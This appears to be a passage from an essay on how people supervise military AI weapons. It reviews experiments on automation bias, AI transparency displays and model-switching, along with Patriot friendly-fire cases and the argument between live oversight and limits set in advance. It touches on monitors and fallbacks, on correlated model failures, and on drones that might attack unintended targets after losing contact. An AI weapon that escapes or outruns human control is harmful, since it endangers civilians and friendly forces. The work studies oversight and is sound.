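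Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, used a similar task but also varied how often the advice was right. The 193 participants, students and local residents, chose the better of two uncrewed vehicles in 120 short missions. The software was right 65% of the time for half the participants and 90% for the other half. Everyone saw how the software had scored the vehicles, and half also saw which hazards it had counted and how much each had changed the score. The hazards also appeared on the map, so anyone who compared the map with this breakdown could find an omission or a miscalculation.

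The extra detail raised the rate of correct acceptances from 88% to 94%. The measure was strict because participants also had to say whether the software's information was accurate. The average time for a correct decision fell from 18.0 to 13.5 seconds, possibly because the detail appeared as icons and bars rather than text.

But the extra detail did not help people reject bad advice. With the 90% reliable software, participants rejected 65% of wrong recommendations when they had the extra detail and 67% when they didn't. Participants with the detail rejected 76% of wrong recommendations from the less reliable software, compared with 65% from the more reliable software. This last difference appeared in a planned comparison but not in the overall statistical test, so the evidence for it is fairly weak.

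Gegoff and colleagues think people checked the details less carefully when the software was usually right, but they did not track eye movements, so they could not confirm this. Other researchers call the general problem the automation conundrum. The more reliable automation becomes, the less likely its supervisor is to notice when to step in. In this experiment, the software failed once in ten missions, and participants learned after every mission whether they had been right. The problem could be worse for the operator of a military AI system, who might see one fault in a thousand decisions and get no such feedback.

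### When more detail makes things worse

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes a US Army Research Laboratory experiment on how much of an agent's reasoning to show. Participants supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles, answered messages from a commander and watched camera feeds for threats. An agent called RoboLeader suggested 18 route changes to each participant over three missions, and six of the suggestions were wrong.

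Wright and colleagues showed one group only the suggestion. A second group also saw the reason for it, and a third saw both the reason and how old the information was, such as one hour or six. They counted how often people accepted a wrong suggestion, as a sign of complacency. They also timed the decisions, since a quick acceptance suggests that the person gave it little thought.

In the first experiment, with 60 participants, giving the reason reduced complacency. Adding the age of the information brought complacency back and worsened performance and trust calibration. The age was relevant, but participants had no clear way to decide what a six-hour-old report meant for their route. The same researchers also analysed eye movements in *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior* (2017), and concluded that people without reasons were probably complacent, while people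 with the most detail were more likely overwhelmed. The two groups would need different displays, even though both may accept the same wrong suggestion.

In a second experiment, participants also had information about the alternative route. The agent's reasons then had little effect on complacency, perhaps because people could compare the routes themselves. The ambiguous detail still seemed to encourage complacency, and differences between individuals mattered more.

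Both experiments suggest keeping a reading off an AI operator's screen if it is relevant but hard to interpret.

Wright and colleagues recruited participants aged 18 to 32 through a university and gave them about an hour and a half of training. Of the 76 people recruited for the first experiment, three had to leave because they fell asleep during their session, even though it included frequent messages and visible threats. A trained soldier would presumably do better.

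### The cost of looking at another screen

A display also takes attention away from everything else. *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025) measured this with an eye tracker. Ten employees of CAE, a simulation company, none with military experience, defended a simulated site using a drone, a patrol boat, a guard, an armed unit and an emergency vehicle. Each did four runs, with and without a language-model assistant, facing either five threats in sequence or 14 that could overlap.

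The assistant followed the state of the simulation, suggested the next step within about ten seconds and answered typed questions. Most of its suggestions were credible, though it also invented a location for the main entrance and told a participant that extra armed units were available. The results were:

| | Few threats, no AI | Few threats, with AI | Many threats, no AI | Many threats, with AI |
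|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats investigated | 100% | 96% | 83.6% | 67.1% |
| Threats resolved | 80.0% | 76.0% | 42.1% | 41.4% |
| Average time before investigating | 40.7 s | 47.5 s | 73.3 s | 73.1 s |

The assistant did not measurably improve outcomes or response times. When there were many threats, participants with the assistant investigated significantly fewer of them, about 9.4 out of 14, compared with 11.7 without it. They spent about a fifth of their time looking at the assistant's window, which took that time away from watching the simulation. They typed only about one substantive question per run, so much of the lost time went to reading.

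Participants also trusted the assistant less when they were busy (52.5) than in the quieter runs (70.0). The assistant did not receive the units' positions, so its advice on priorities was probably of limited use when several threats appeared at once.

The experiment tested ten novices using an unpolished window full of text, so it is weak evidence about what a good display could do for a trained crew. It is more useful as a warning about adding panels to a warfighter's screen. The results give some support for having a separate AI operator, who could read the details while the warfighter watches the battle. But the AI operator could also be distracted, on a smaller scale, if a panel of explanations for one model draws attention away from the alarms for the others.

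### Live confidence in the cockpit

The most encouraging result comes from aviation. Ice on an aircraft can make it stall, and the right response depends on where the ice has formed. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006), 30 flight instructors each flew 28 approaches in a simulator that moved like an aircraft, using a decision aid based on a neural network to help them detect and handle icing. Half were told only how reliable the aid was overall, and the other half saw its confidence continually updated during the flight.

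Pilots with the live confidence display had significantly fewer stalls. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. The changing confidence reading helped experienced people decide, under time pressure, when to rely on a neural network, which is close to what *War Elephants* aims for.

Two features of the task may have made the display work better than it would in a weapon. A confidence reading helps only if it falls when the aid is likely to be wrong, and the image models in Lehmann and colleagues' satellite study stayed confident when cloud covered the picture. The pilots could also feel and see how the aircraft responded, so they soon had independent evidence of whether a response was working. An operator watching an AI model label distant vehicles would usually have to wait much longer for such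 evidence.

An earlier icing experiment, reported in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, compared a status display, which described the icing, with a command display, which told the pilot what to do. Twenty-seven pilots, nine with each display and nine with neither, flew 20 simulated approaches. Both displays helped pilots handle the icing when the information was accurate. When it was inaccurate, they did worse than pilots with no aid, especially if it came as a command or the icing was unfamiliar. Sarter and colleagues therefore recommend status displays for high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

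An AI operator's screen could show a status, such as "Unfamiliar scene", or a command, such as "Switch to model B". The command is quicker to follow, but it encourages the operator to accept the monitor's conclusion without considering why the scene is unfamiliar or whether model B would do better.

### Choosing between models

*War Elephants* expects operators to choose the best of several models. A pilot study in *Enabling Understanding of Model Behavior by non-AI Expert Decision Makers* (Krueger, Manning and colleagues, 2023) tested a version of this task. The researchers trained three networks to identify cars in photographs. The networks were about equally accurate but made different mistakes. One had extra training that made it more likely to confuse cars with the same body style, and another had training that made it more likely to confuse cars of the same make.

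The participants were officers with advanced degrees in science or engineering. They had to choose the network that best suited their organization's needs, so some mistakes were more acceptable than others. The military equivalent would be preferring a model that confuses two kinds of tank to one that confuses tanks with buses, even if both make the same number of mistakes.

Krueger and colleagues compared two ways of visualizing the networks. A t-SNE plot shows a network's internal representations in two dimensions, placing images with similar representations close together. The researchers' own "mistake structure matrix" shows only the errors and marks those where the network still got the body style or make right. Most participants chose the wrong network when they had standard metrics and visualizations, but the matrix led to better choices.

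Technically educated participants mostly couldn't choose the right network using the t-SNE plot, which, like the displays in *War Elephants*, shows a network's interior. Tight, well-separated clusters don't show which mistakes matter to the user, even though they look like a sign of quality. These results are preliminary. The participants were the researchers' colleagues, and the researchers planned a full experiment with Army procurement staff. Participants chose between fixed networks, whereas an AI operator would have to choose while conditions were changing.

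The mistake matrix would be simple to add to an operator's screen, next to the list of available models. It summarizes past mistakes, so it could help the operator choose a replacement model but would not show that the current one had started to fail in a new way.

### Reviews of the evidence

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments, nine of them in military settings, that compared more and less transparent automation in safety-critical work. Transparency tended to help, and most of the experiments that measured workload found that it stayed the same or fell. The evidence was most promising for people who responded to the automation's proposals or who supervised it and could take over, and less clear for people who only monitored it.

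Of the 17 experiments in the review, 12 used students or other non-experts and only four used experts. Two of those four counted ordinary car drivers as experts. The experiments had between 10 and 176 participants.

In one of the studies in the review, Skraaning and Jamieson tested displays with licensed nuclear power plant operators. Displays of what individual automatic components were doing helped the operators respond faster and detect more problems. In another experiment, an agent ran the start-up of a whole plant, and separate displays showed the operators what it was doing. These displays brought no clear benefit when something went wrong. The operators also detected fewer deviations in the plant and checked its condition less often.

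This second arrangement closely resembles an AI operator's, in which a trained professional watches a capable agent on a purpose-built screen. The operators may have watched the agent's activities instead of the plant, or taken an orderly display as a sign that all was well. If so, a military display would do better to show the model's state next to independent evidence about the mission, such as readings from a second sensor, than on a screen by itself.

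Uncontrolled studies report that transparency increases trust more often than controlled experiments do. *Atlas of Human-AI Interaction* (2025) extracted claims about transparency and trust from published papers. Transparency increased trust in 94 of the 103 claims from uncontrolled observation. It increased trust in eight of the 14 claims from controlled experiments and had no effect in the other six. Several claims may come from the same paper, so these are not counts of independent studies. A designer who had read only the uncontrolled work would probably overestimate how consistently transparency increases trust. More trust also isn't necessarily better. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025), which covers autonomous ships, concludes that transparency does not always produce calibrated trust.

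DARPA's Explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021, funded many user evaluations of explanation methods. In a 2021 retrospective, David Gunning and colleagues reported that users preferred systems with explanations to those that only gave decisions. Explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need them, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, which is more encouraging than what Nguyen and colleagues found. The difference may depend on whether the explanation contains something the user can recognize as a mistake, such as a highlighted patch of background.

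Many experiments also leave out the AI failures that operators are there to catch. In *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning*, an article about one of its own studies, the U.S. Army noted that research on human-agent teams had largely used agents that never made mistakes. Such experiments can show that a display is easy to follow, but not that it helps anyone notice a failure.

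### Remedies for over-reliance

One common proposal is to make people commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. A person who has written down "civilian" should notice when the AI's answer is "hostile", and has a reason to check which is right.

Nguyen and colleagues' results suggest that committing to a first judgement isn't enough. Their software recorded one for every alert, but participants in the chat group kept only 11% of their correct judgements when the AI was wrong. The experiment had no group that skipped this step, so committing first may have helped somewhat. Participants also didn't have to defend their first answer or explain why they changed it.

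Committing to an answer before seeing the model's would also be difficult during a mission. If a model labels one object per second and a person needs ten seconds to judge an image, the person can judge at most a tenth of them. Software could instead pick images at random for the operator to label before it reveals the model's answer. A hundred such checks would take about 17 minutes. Disagreement on 20 of them would be a useful warning, although it wouldn't show whether the model or the operator was wrong. An operator could also commit before a mission, while there is still time to think, by writing down the conditions in which the model should not be trusted, such as fog.

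Stronger versions of this idea are called cognitive forcing functions, features that make people stop and think before they decide. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that an interface should prevent quick agreement when the model's confidence is low. For example, users might have to match the AI's claim to a particular trend in a graph before confirming a response. The researchers have not yet tested this.

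Using low confidence as the trigger would let through the confident mistakes that Nguyen and colleagues deliberately included in their alerts. The consequences of the decision might be a better trigger. An operator would then have to give a reason before returning a suspect model to service, but could switch one off immediately. This would slow down only the choice to rely on the AI, which makes sense as long as switching it off is in fact safer.

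A system can also adapt to the user's trust. In *Wires Crossed in A Digital World*, Chaparro Osman, Rebensky and colleagues (2023) designed a tool that recommends articles to intelligence analysts. It tracks which articles users open, accept or reject, predicts when their trust is falling, and intervenes to repair it. The early design was based partly on hour-long sessions with two people. They tended to open good recommendations before deciding whether to accept them, and to reject poor ones without opening them.

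For someone operating an AI system, the software would also need to detect excessive trust. If the operator had dismissed the last 30 amber warnings without opening any, the software could require them to examine the next one more closely. But an operator who learns how the software measures diligence could just click more often.

Training could address the problem more directly. Nguyen and colleagues mention earlier work on tutorials that reveal an AI's limitations. Instructors could also insert known faults into simulated missions, including some where the AI is confidently wrong, and record how many each operator catches with and without the display. This would give operators practice with rare failures and measure $b$, the rate at which they accept wrong advice, which can't be determined from overall accuracy alone.

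### Tests with soldiers

The Pentagon set up a centre in 2023 to develop ways of measuring calibrated trust in AI. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), part of the centre's work, reports data collected from 114 soldiers at six events, including a tabletop wargame, a virtual environment, mock battles and live firing. The soldiers worked with armed drones and four-legged robots, and filled in questionnaires before and after using them. The researchers also recorded many of the soldiers on video.

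These conditions are far more realistic than those in a university laboratory, and the equipment failed as it might in the field. One live-fire exercise ended when all three drones had broken. In another, a robot malfunctioned and only four of six soldiers could complete a round of practice.

Methods for measuring soldiers' trust are at an earlier stage. Existing questionnaires rely mostly on civilians or on young military personnel with little operational experience, so Mezzacappa and colleagues wrote their own, with questions on topics such as covering fire and avoiding attacks on friendly troops. A statistical analysis suggested that the new questionnaire might not measure trust cleanly, partly because some questions were confusing. The paper is an overview of the programme and doesn't compare soldiers' trust with how well the weapons performed, so it can't show whether the trust was calibrated.

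None of the experiments discussed here gave military operators a live view of a network's internals during a mission, though each element of that setup has had some testing. Users of the Harvard chatbot dashboard saw live readings from inside a model, but they were civilians asking about clothes and holidays. The officers in Krueger and colleagues' study saw a static picture of a network's interior. The pilots in McGuirl and Sarter's study had a live display during a dangerous simulated task, but it showed the aid's confidence, not its activations.

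## From a warning to an intervention

An operator who notices that a model is failing still has to choose a response, and any response can do damage. *War Elephants* covers most of the options but gives no timings, so the times in this table are rough guesses for a system with a working radio link.

| Response | Signal that would justify it | Likely time | What it can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more information | One doubtful output, with time to spare | 5–30 seconds | The chance to act may pass while the operator reads |
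| Override one decision | Evidence from outside the model that the output is wrong | 1–10 seconds | A correct decision, if the operator is mistaken |
| Swap the model | Repeated faults in vehicles running the same model, and a replacement with a better record in these conditions | Under a second if the replacement is already running, minutes if the operator has to compare records | The warfighter's expectations, and any object the old model was following |
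| Hand over to a rule-based fallback | No available model suits the conditions, or supervision has lapsed | Under a second if automatic | The mission, if the rules can't handle it |
| Disengage | Several different models show the same anomaly, or the system is about to cross a fixed limit | Seconds to order, longer to withdraw | Whatever the system was defending |

The signal must be stronger when a mistaken response would do more harm. A weak signal is enough to justify stopping a drone's search of an empty field, because a mistake would lose only a few minutes. Stopping a battery from firing while it defends a city against missiles requires much better evidence.

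A low trust score shows that a label is doubtful, but not what the right label is. That is reason enough to ask for more information, but to override the label with any confidence, the operator needs another source, such as a second sensor or the warfighter's knowledge of the area. Only a pattern of faults justifies swapping the model. Even a good model makes occasional mistakes, and an operator who swapped after each one would keep replacing one imperfect model with another.

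### Swapping models

Feldman and colleagues propose running several models at once. This makes a swap fast, because the replacement has already processed the recent video and is following the same objects. But three models of equal size need three times as much computation as one, which is a lot for a small drone's battery.

Their paper also proposes models with different tactics. Mahouts often got their elephants drunk before combat, which made them more aggressive but harder to control. By analogy, a weapon might carry one model trained to avoid contact with the enemy and, for very special conditions, another with unrestricted targeting. Humans would directly control changes between models, and each change should probably expire after a set time, because the radio link could fail just after an operator has selected the aggressive model.

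Frequently switching between two controllers can make a vehicle unstable even if each controller is stable on its own, so engineers often set a minimum time between switches.

Swapping in another model helps only if the replacement doesn't share the fault. Models trained on similar data often do share faults. If none of their training sets includes mobile cranes, for example, none of the models has learned what a crane looks like. Suppose three models label vehicles as hostile or friendly, and each is wrong 10% of the time. Their errors might all be independent, or the three might fail together in 5% of scenes and have independent errors otherwise.

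| | Independent errors | Partly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| All three models are wrong | 0.1% of scenes | 5.0% of scenes |
| A unanimous answer is wrong | 0.14% of the time | 5.8% of the time |
| The replacement is wrong when the first model is wrong | 10% of the time | 53% of the time |

When the models' errors are partly shared, agreement among all three reduces the error rate only from 10% to 5.8%, so it is weak evidence that the label is right. Switching to another model after the first has failed would give another wrong answer about half the time. Disagreement is still informative, because at least one of the models must be wrong.

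*War Elephants* calls for models with different architectures "and/or" different training data. The "or" is a weakness, because networks with different architectures still have the same gaps if they are trained on the same pictures. An engineer choosing the models would do better to vary the data and sensors first, and to count how often the models fail on the same scenes.

### When many models or the radio link fail

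Under the scheme's disengagement rule, the AI stops fighting if a significant portion of the models show the same anomaly. The rule covers cases in which swapping models would not help. This makes sense because models that differ should have different weaknesses, so a fault that appears in all of them probably comes from outside the models, such as smoke, a damaged camera or an enemy decoy.

Applying the rule is harder because networks with different architectures have no units in common, so "the same anomaly" has no obvious meaning at the level of activations. Engineers could instead compare each model's reading with that model's own normal range and count how many models are far outside their range, but they would still have to decide what proportion of models is significant. The rule also misses any error that all the models make confidently, because none of them would show an anomaly.

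Disengaging a system does not require destroying it. Feldman and colleagues describe a campaign in 1023 in which saboteurs drugged the water of Mahmud of Ghazni's war elephants, and the animals rampaged through his camp. Mahmud ordered the elephants killed, but their handlers regained enough control to lead them into the forest to recover. The modern equivalent is to withdraw the AI weapons and examine them for the flaw, which would take them out of the battle for some time.

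If communications fail, the AI proxy that has been learning from the human operators takes over supervision. The rule-based failsafe takes control once the system misbehaves or has run without a human for longer than a preset time.

If the time limit is 15 minutes, an enemy who can jam the link for that long can send the weapons home. A three-hour limit makes this harder, but the proxy may then supervise lethal force for three hours in conditions its teachers never faced. An enemy who learned what triggers the shared anomaly could also trigger it deliberately to switch off a whole force.

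Feldman and colleagues warn that swarms add another danger, since drones that lose contact might attack each other or targets nobody has designated. Darius's elephants did something similar at a battle in 331 BC, when they lost their mahouts in a confined space and lashed out in all directions, doing more harm to their own side than to Alexander's. Feldman and colleagues want software to detect when a swarm is losing coordination and disengage the affected weapons. Each drone would have to be able to do this by itself, since a command from outside might not arrive.

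### Verified backups in aircraft

Aircraft engineers have a more rigorous version of the fallback, called run-time assurance. A complex controller, which nobody can fully verify, flies the aircraft. A simple monitor repeatedly checks whether a backup controller could still keep the aircraft safe if it took over now. The monitor hands control to the backup just before that stops being possible. Engineers have to verify only the monitor, the switch and the backup, which are all much simpler than the main controller.

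The F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system works on the same principle, although the controller it overrides is usually the pilot. It predicts the aircraft's path over a terrain map. If a crash is imminent and the pilot hasn't reacted, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and then returns control.

A hypothetical drone that must not cross a boundary shows how engineers set the switching point. If the drone flies towards the boundary at speed $v$, the handover takes time $\tau$ and the backup can brake at rate $a$, the monitor must switch no later than this distance from the boundary:

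$$d = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

The drone, flying at 30 metres per second and braking at 5 metres per second squared, needs 90 metres to stop. An automatic handover that takes half a second adds 15 metres, so the monitor switches at 105 metres. A person who needs ten seconds to decide could also do the monitor's job, but the drone travels 300 metres in that time, so the warning has to come at 390 metres.

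The monitor needs only the drone's position and speed, which other instruments can measure, and doesn't have to establish whether the main controller is working well. This makes run-time assurance more reliable than an activation display for problems that engineers can express as a physical limit.

A monitor can't solve the identification problem, because nobody has a formula for the boundary between a bus and a tank. It could stop a weapon from firing outside an area, after a deadline or near a listed hospital, but it would not detect that the model had labelled a bus inside the permitted area as a tank. A safe backup is also harder to define for a weapon, because holding fire protects people the weapon might hit by mistake but exposes the people it is defending.

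Feldman and colleagues expect their failsafe to follow the rules of engagement strictly, because it is conventional software. But those rules treat hostile and friendly objects differently, so the failsafe needs a way to tell them apart. It would repeat the neural network's mistakes if it used the network's labels, and its own fixed criteria could also be wrong.

### A hypothetical time budget

Suppose one operator supervises twelve vehicles, each of which raises an alert every two minutes, and needs ten seconds to deal with an alert. These figures are hypothetical. The share of the operator's time that the alerts take up is

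$$U = \frac{N s}{T} = \frac{12 \times 10}{120} = 1$$

where $N$ is the number of vehicles, $s$ is the time per alert and $T$ is the time between one vehicle's alerts. There are six alerts a minute and each takes ten seconds, so they fill the operator's whole minute. No time remains for comparing models, talking to the warfighter or looking for patterns.

The trouble starts well before twelve vehicles, because alerts don't arrive at even intervals. If they arrive at random and each takes exactly ten seconds, a standard queueing formula gives the average time an alert waits before the operator gets to it:

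$$W = \frac{U s}{2(1-U)}$$

| Vehicles | Share of time taken up | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 1.7 s |
| 6 | 50% | 5 s |
| 9 | 75% | 15 s |
| 11 | 92% | 55 s |
| 12 | 100% | Keeps growing |

Now suppose an engagement lasts six seconds from detection to firing. The operator can't act in time even with a single vehicle, because dealing with an alert takes ten seconds. More operators would shorten the queue, but each alert would still take ten seconds.

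The weapon's behavior in those six seconds therefore depends on a default set beforehand. If the weapon fires unless a person stops it, the alert makes no difference to that engagement. If the alert makes the weapon wait for a person's response, the operator has time to decide, though the target may get away or strike first. An operator could still swap or withdraw the model before the next engagement.

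### The Patriot cases of 2003

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system shows that operators can also fail when they have time. In its semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only when an operator authorizes it, and in its automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it.

Hawley, an Army Research Laboratory psychologist, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier US system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates lower down, where traffic is denser and mistaken identification is more likely. Its automatic mode was also nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which operators could influence an engagement.

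Early in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. Caplin (2004), then a British defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had misidentified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and had fired under its self-defence rules. One of several other contributing factors was the Tornado's "identification friend or foe" equipment, which answers coded signals from friendly forces. It had probably lost power, according to FlightGlobal (2004), although it appeared to the crew to be working normally.

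The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. A summary of the inquiry by the UK Ministry of Defence concludes that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A minute is long enough for six checks in the hypothetical time budget. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training covered generic threats rather than false alarms.

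Afterwards, commanders wanted a second look before the system fired, so they left it in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. It couldn't fire until someone made them ready again. On 2 April (Bertuccelli, 2004), radar interference produced a false ballistic missile on the screen. Hawley recounts that the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker looked for a missile that didn't exist and found a US Navy F/A-18. The interceptor destroyed the aircraft, killing the pilot.

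This is the clearest real example of an intervention that did the opposite of what was intended. What happened when the launchers were made ready depended on a mode that the director either didn't know about or had forgotten. Someone operating an AI system could make a similar mistake by returning a model to service without realizing that the weapon was set to fire automatically. A button labelled "Ready: weapon will fire automatically" would be safer than one labelled "Ready".

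In a third incident, a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery that its pilot mistook for an enemy missile site. Bertuccelli lists no injuries.

### What the inquiries said about displays, training and trust

The Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory committee to the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success because it had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. But the Board found the system's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software poorly suited to the war. The designers had prepared for heavy missile attacks, in which automatic operation and trust in the software would make sense. In 30 days, however, the batteries faced nine missiles and some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft.

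The error was rare but serious because engagements were also rare. Two wrongful engagements in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000, but there were only 11 engagements altogether, so 18% of them hit friendly aircraft. For the same reason, most alarms are false when faults are rare.

The screen did little to help a crew notice the error. According to MIT Technology Review, it showed the computers' conclusions as icons. An icon for a missile looks the same whether the classification is firm or marginal. The Tornado's classification would probably have changed within moments, so it might have helped to display how long and how steadily a track had kept its classification. This is speculation, but such a display would need only data the system already had.

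Crews also lacked outside information. The Board found that links between air-defence systems were weak and wrote that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". The proposal in *War Elephants* depends on remote operators, so a weapon would be similarly isolated whenever its link failed.

Training made crews less likely to question the screen. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that operational tests had already revealed the misclassification problem, but this information never reached operator training. An Army inquiry criticized the emphasis on "rote drills" and called the system "too lethal" for crews trained to such a limited standard. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the officers who controlled Patriot's fire had also trained mainly against ballistic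 missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had atrophied.

Razin and Alexander (2024), in *Developing AI Trust*, argue that in both fatal cases the operators had the time and the means to conclude that the tracks were not missiles, and could have stopped the launch or destroyed the interceptors in flight. They blame training that taught operators to trust the system when it reported something unusual. An Army board wanted to reprimand the tactical director in the F/A-18 case for not ending the engagement. Hawley thought this unfair, because the crews had done what the Army taught them. Hawley's view is more useful to a designer, since another crew with the same training and screen would probably have acted the same way.

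It is harder to tell which remedy worked. War on the Rocks credits a switch to manual engagement with ending the incidents. Hawley says that the Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to fire even in self-defence, and that no more enemy missiles came. So the rest of the war did not test whether crews under manual control could protect friendly aircraft and still stop missiles.

The Army later taught crews to question the system's classifications, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script. A more recent friendly-fire incident in Kuwait may or may not be another case. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* reports a general view that a Kuwaiti-operated Patriot was responsible, but also that anonymous sources blamed a Kuwaiti fighter jet. An investigation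 was still under way when the article appeared.

A display that works for one service's crews may fail with another's. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis and concludes that organizations can use the same tools in very different ways.

### The pace of targeting and the trust of airmen

In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. They were concerned that there is less time to intervene as AI takes a larger part in identifying and recommending targets (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

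Approval can become a formality when a system recommends targets faster than a person can check them. If, hypothetically, a system recommends 60 targets an hour and a proper check takes five minutes, one person can check 12 in that hour. The other 48 either wait or are approved after only a glance, but every strike would still have a human approval on record.

Defence against drones leaves even less time. Barrett (2026), in *‘It’s not science fiction’*, reports a panel at which Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of the counter-drone company Epirus, described threat times of seconds. Hiatt wants people to be "in the loop" at first, but eventually to start the loop and then stay outside it. Another company's technology chief argued that US defences must evolve with the threat. Both work for defence companies, but the time pressure is real. A drone flying at 30 metres per second covers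 300 metres in ten seconds.

Most of this evidence is testimony and opinion. An exception is a 2025 experiment by Price and colleagues, in which ten novices facing many simulated threats investigated fewer of them when they had an AI assistant.

Defenders of current practice reply that people are still in charge. A Defense Department official told NOTUS in June 2026 that a human operator has always been in the loop, although the department's directive on autonomous weapons does not require it. Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, who wants simpler cockpit interfaces for controlling drones, also assumes that pilots will keep making the decisions. These replies are about who has the authority to decide, but the witnesses' complaint was about whether that person has enough time to use it.

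Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, by contrast, said "Let the AI do it" in July 2026 when comparing machines with human operators (Stassis, 2026, *‘Let the AI do it’*). He also said that simulations and exercises would be key to building trust between operators and the Air Force's new uncrewed combat aircraft (Stassis, 2026, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*).

It is less clear whether airmen already trust AI agents. Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, reports that making leaders and operators comfortable with agents will require new doctrine, training and permissions. This suggests that many are not yet comfortable, but doesn't show how many. Comfort alone is also the wrong target, since the Patriot crews of 2003 were comfortable with their system. Exercises would teach calibrated trust only if the AI sometimes failed and the crews had to notice.

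### Supervising live or setting limits beforehand

Some researchers conclude that control has to come earlier. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argue that direct human control removes the speed that makes military AI attractive and relies on continuous radio links that an enemy can disrupt. They propose that a commander set the purpose, acceptable risk and limits of a mission, then let the machine act within them. Their model is mission command, in which commanders give subordinates an aim and let them work out how to achieve it.

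A related idea, credited to Devitt, is the advance control directive. It borrows from medicine, where patients can specify in advance which treatments they would accept if they became unable to decide. A commander might similarly permit a drone to attack only radar vehicles, within a given area and before a given hour, and require it to withdraw if its input became unfamiliar. Run-time assurance could enforce the area and the deadline, but enforcing the withdrawal condition would require one of the same imperfect detectors that an operator's display would use.

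There are arguments against live supervision besides speed. Hawley thinks it is unrealistic to expect someone monitoring an automated system to stay vigilant for long periods. The general who commissioned the Army laboratory's study of the Patriot cases described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley adds that automation can increase the need for training, because operators must understand a complex system well enough to intervene in rare situations that routine practice doesn't cover.

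Better AI may not help, because supervisors tend to notice less as automation becomes more reliable. *From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026) cites Zerilli and colleagues' conclusion that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable.

The causes of an accident may also lie years before the mission. *Machine Failing* (2024) examines the Patriot losses alongside the USS Vincennes's shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988, the USS McCain's collision with a tanker in 2017 and software upgrades during the 2021 Kabul airlift. It traces such accidents to flaws in how the military buys systems and develops software. On this view, using a live display to correct a bad design is late and expensive.

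But controls set in advance depend on someone's forecast of the mission, and Patriot also shows how that forecast can be wrong. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* points out that the advance decision to rely on automatic mode assumed heavy missile attacks, and that when this assumption proved wrong, the operators were in no position to question the sensors. Tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify what it tracked, but they covered far fewer situations than the war did. Razin and Alexander count a few intercept tests against aircraft, tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated flight paths before the war, compared with tens of thousands of real flights during it. Many of those flights had features that the tests lacked.

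Mission command also fits machines imperfectly. In a table in their paper, Hepworth and colleagues themselves mark mutual trust as inapplicable to machines, and rate understanding, orders and commander's intent as only partly applicable. A human subordinate who finds that the situation has changed can often work out what the commander would now want. A targeting model that mistakes a bus for a tank would attack the bus while appearing to follow its instructions. Mission command includes monitoring the situation and progress, so someone still has to watch.

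AI that proposes plans raises a further problem for both sides. Pfaff distinguishes puzzles, such as identifying a vehicle, which have a right answer, from mysteries, such as predicting an enemy's intentions, which don't. In principle, an operator can check a vehicle's label and replace a model that keeps mislabeling vehicles, but even a failed plan may have been the best one available. Pfaff would therefore judge whether the whole team of people and machines keeps revising its understanding of the situation as events change. An operator doing this would look for drift over several rounds of decisions, which may take hours.

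That difference in timescale resolves part of the disagreement. Only limits set beforehand can work within a six-second engagement, but over hours or days a person can notice that the assumptions behind those limits no longer hold. Hawley does not accept automatic operation as the normal way to use Patriot in crowded skies, but does accept it against a mass missile attack, which would overwhelm people trying to approve each shot. The Defense Science Board wanted more operator oversight, and expected future wars to involve missile and air defence at the same time. Someone would then have to judge which mode suits the situation and switch when it changes.

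A slower intervention can go wrong too. Commanders added the standby procedure in the roughly ten days between the loss of the Tornado and that of the F/A-18. The F/A-18 was lost when an officer brought the launchers back to ready. A rehearsal with a false missile track might have exposed the danger beforehand.
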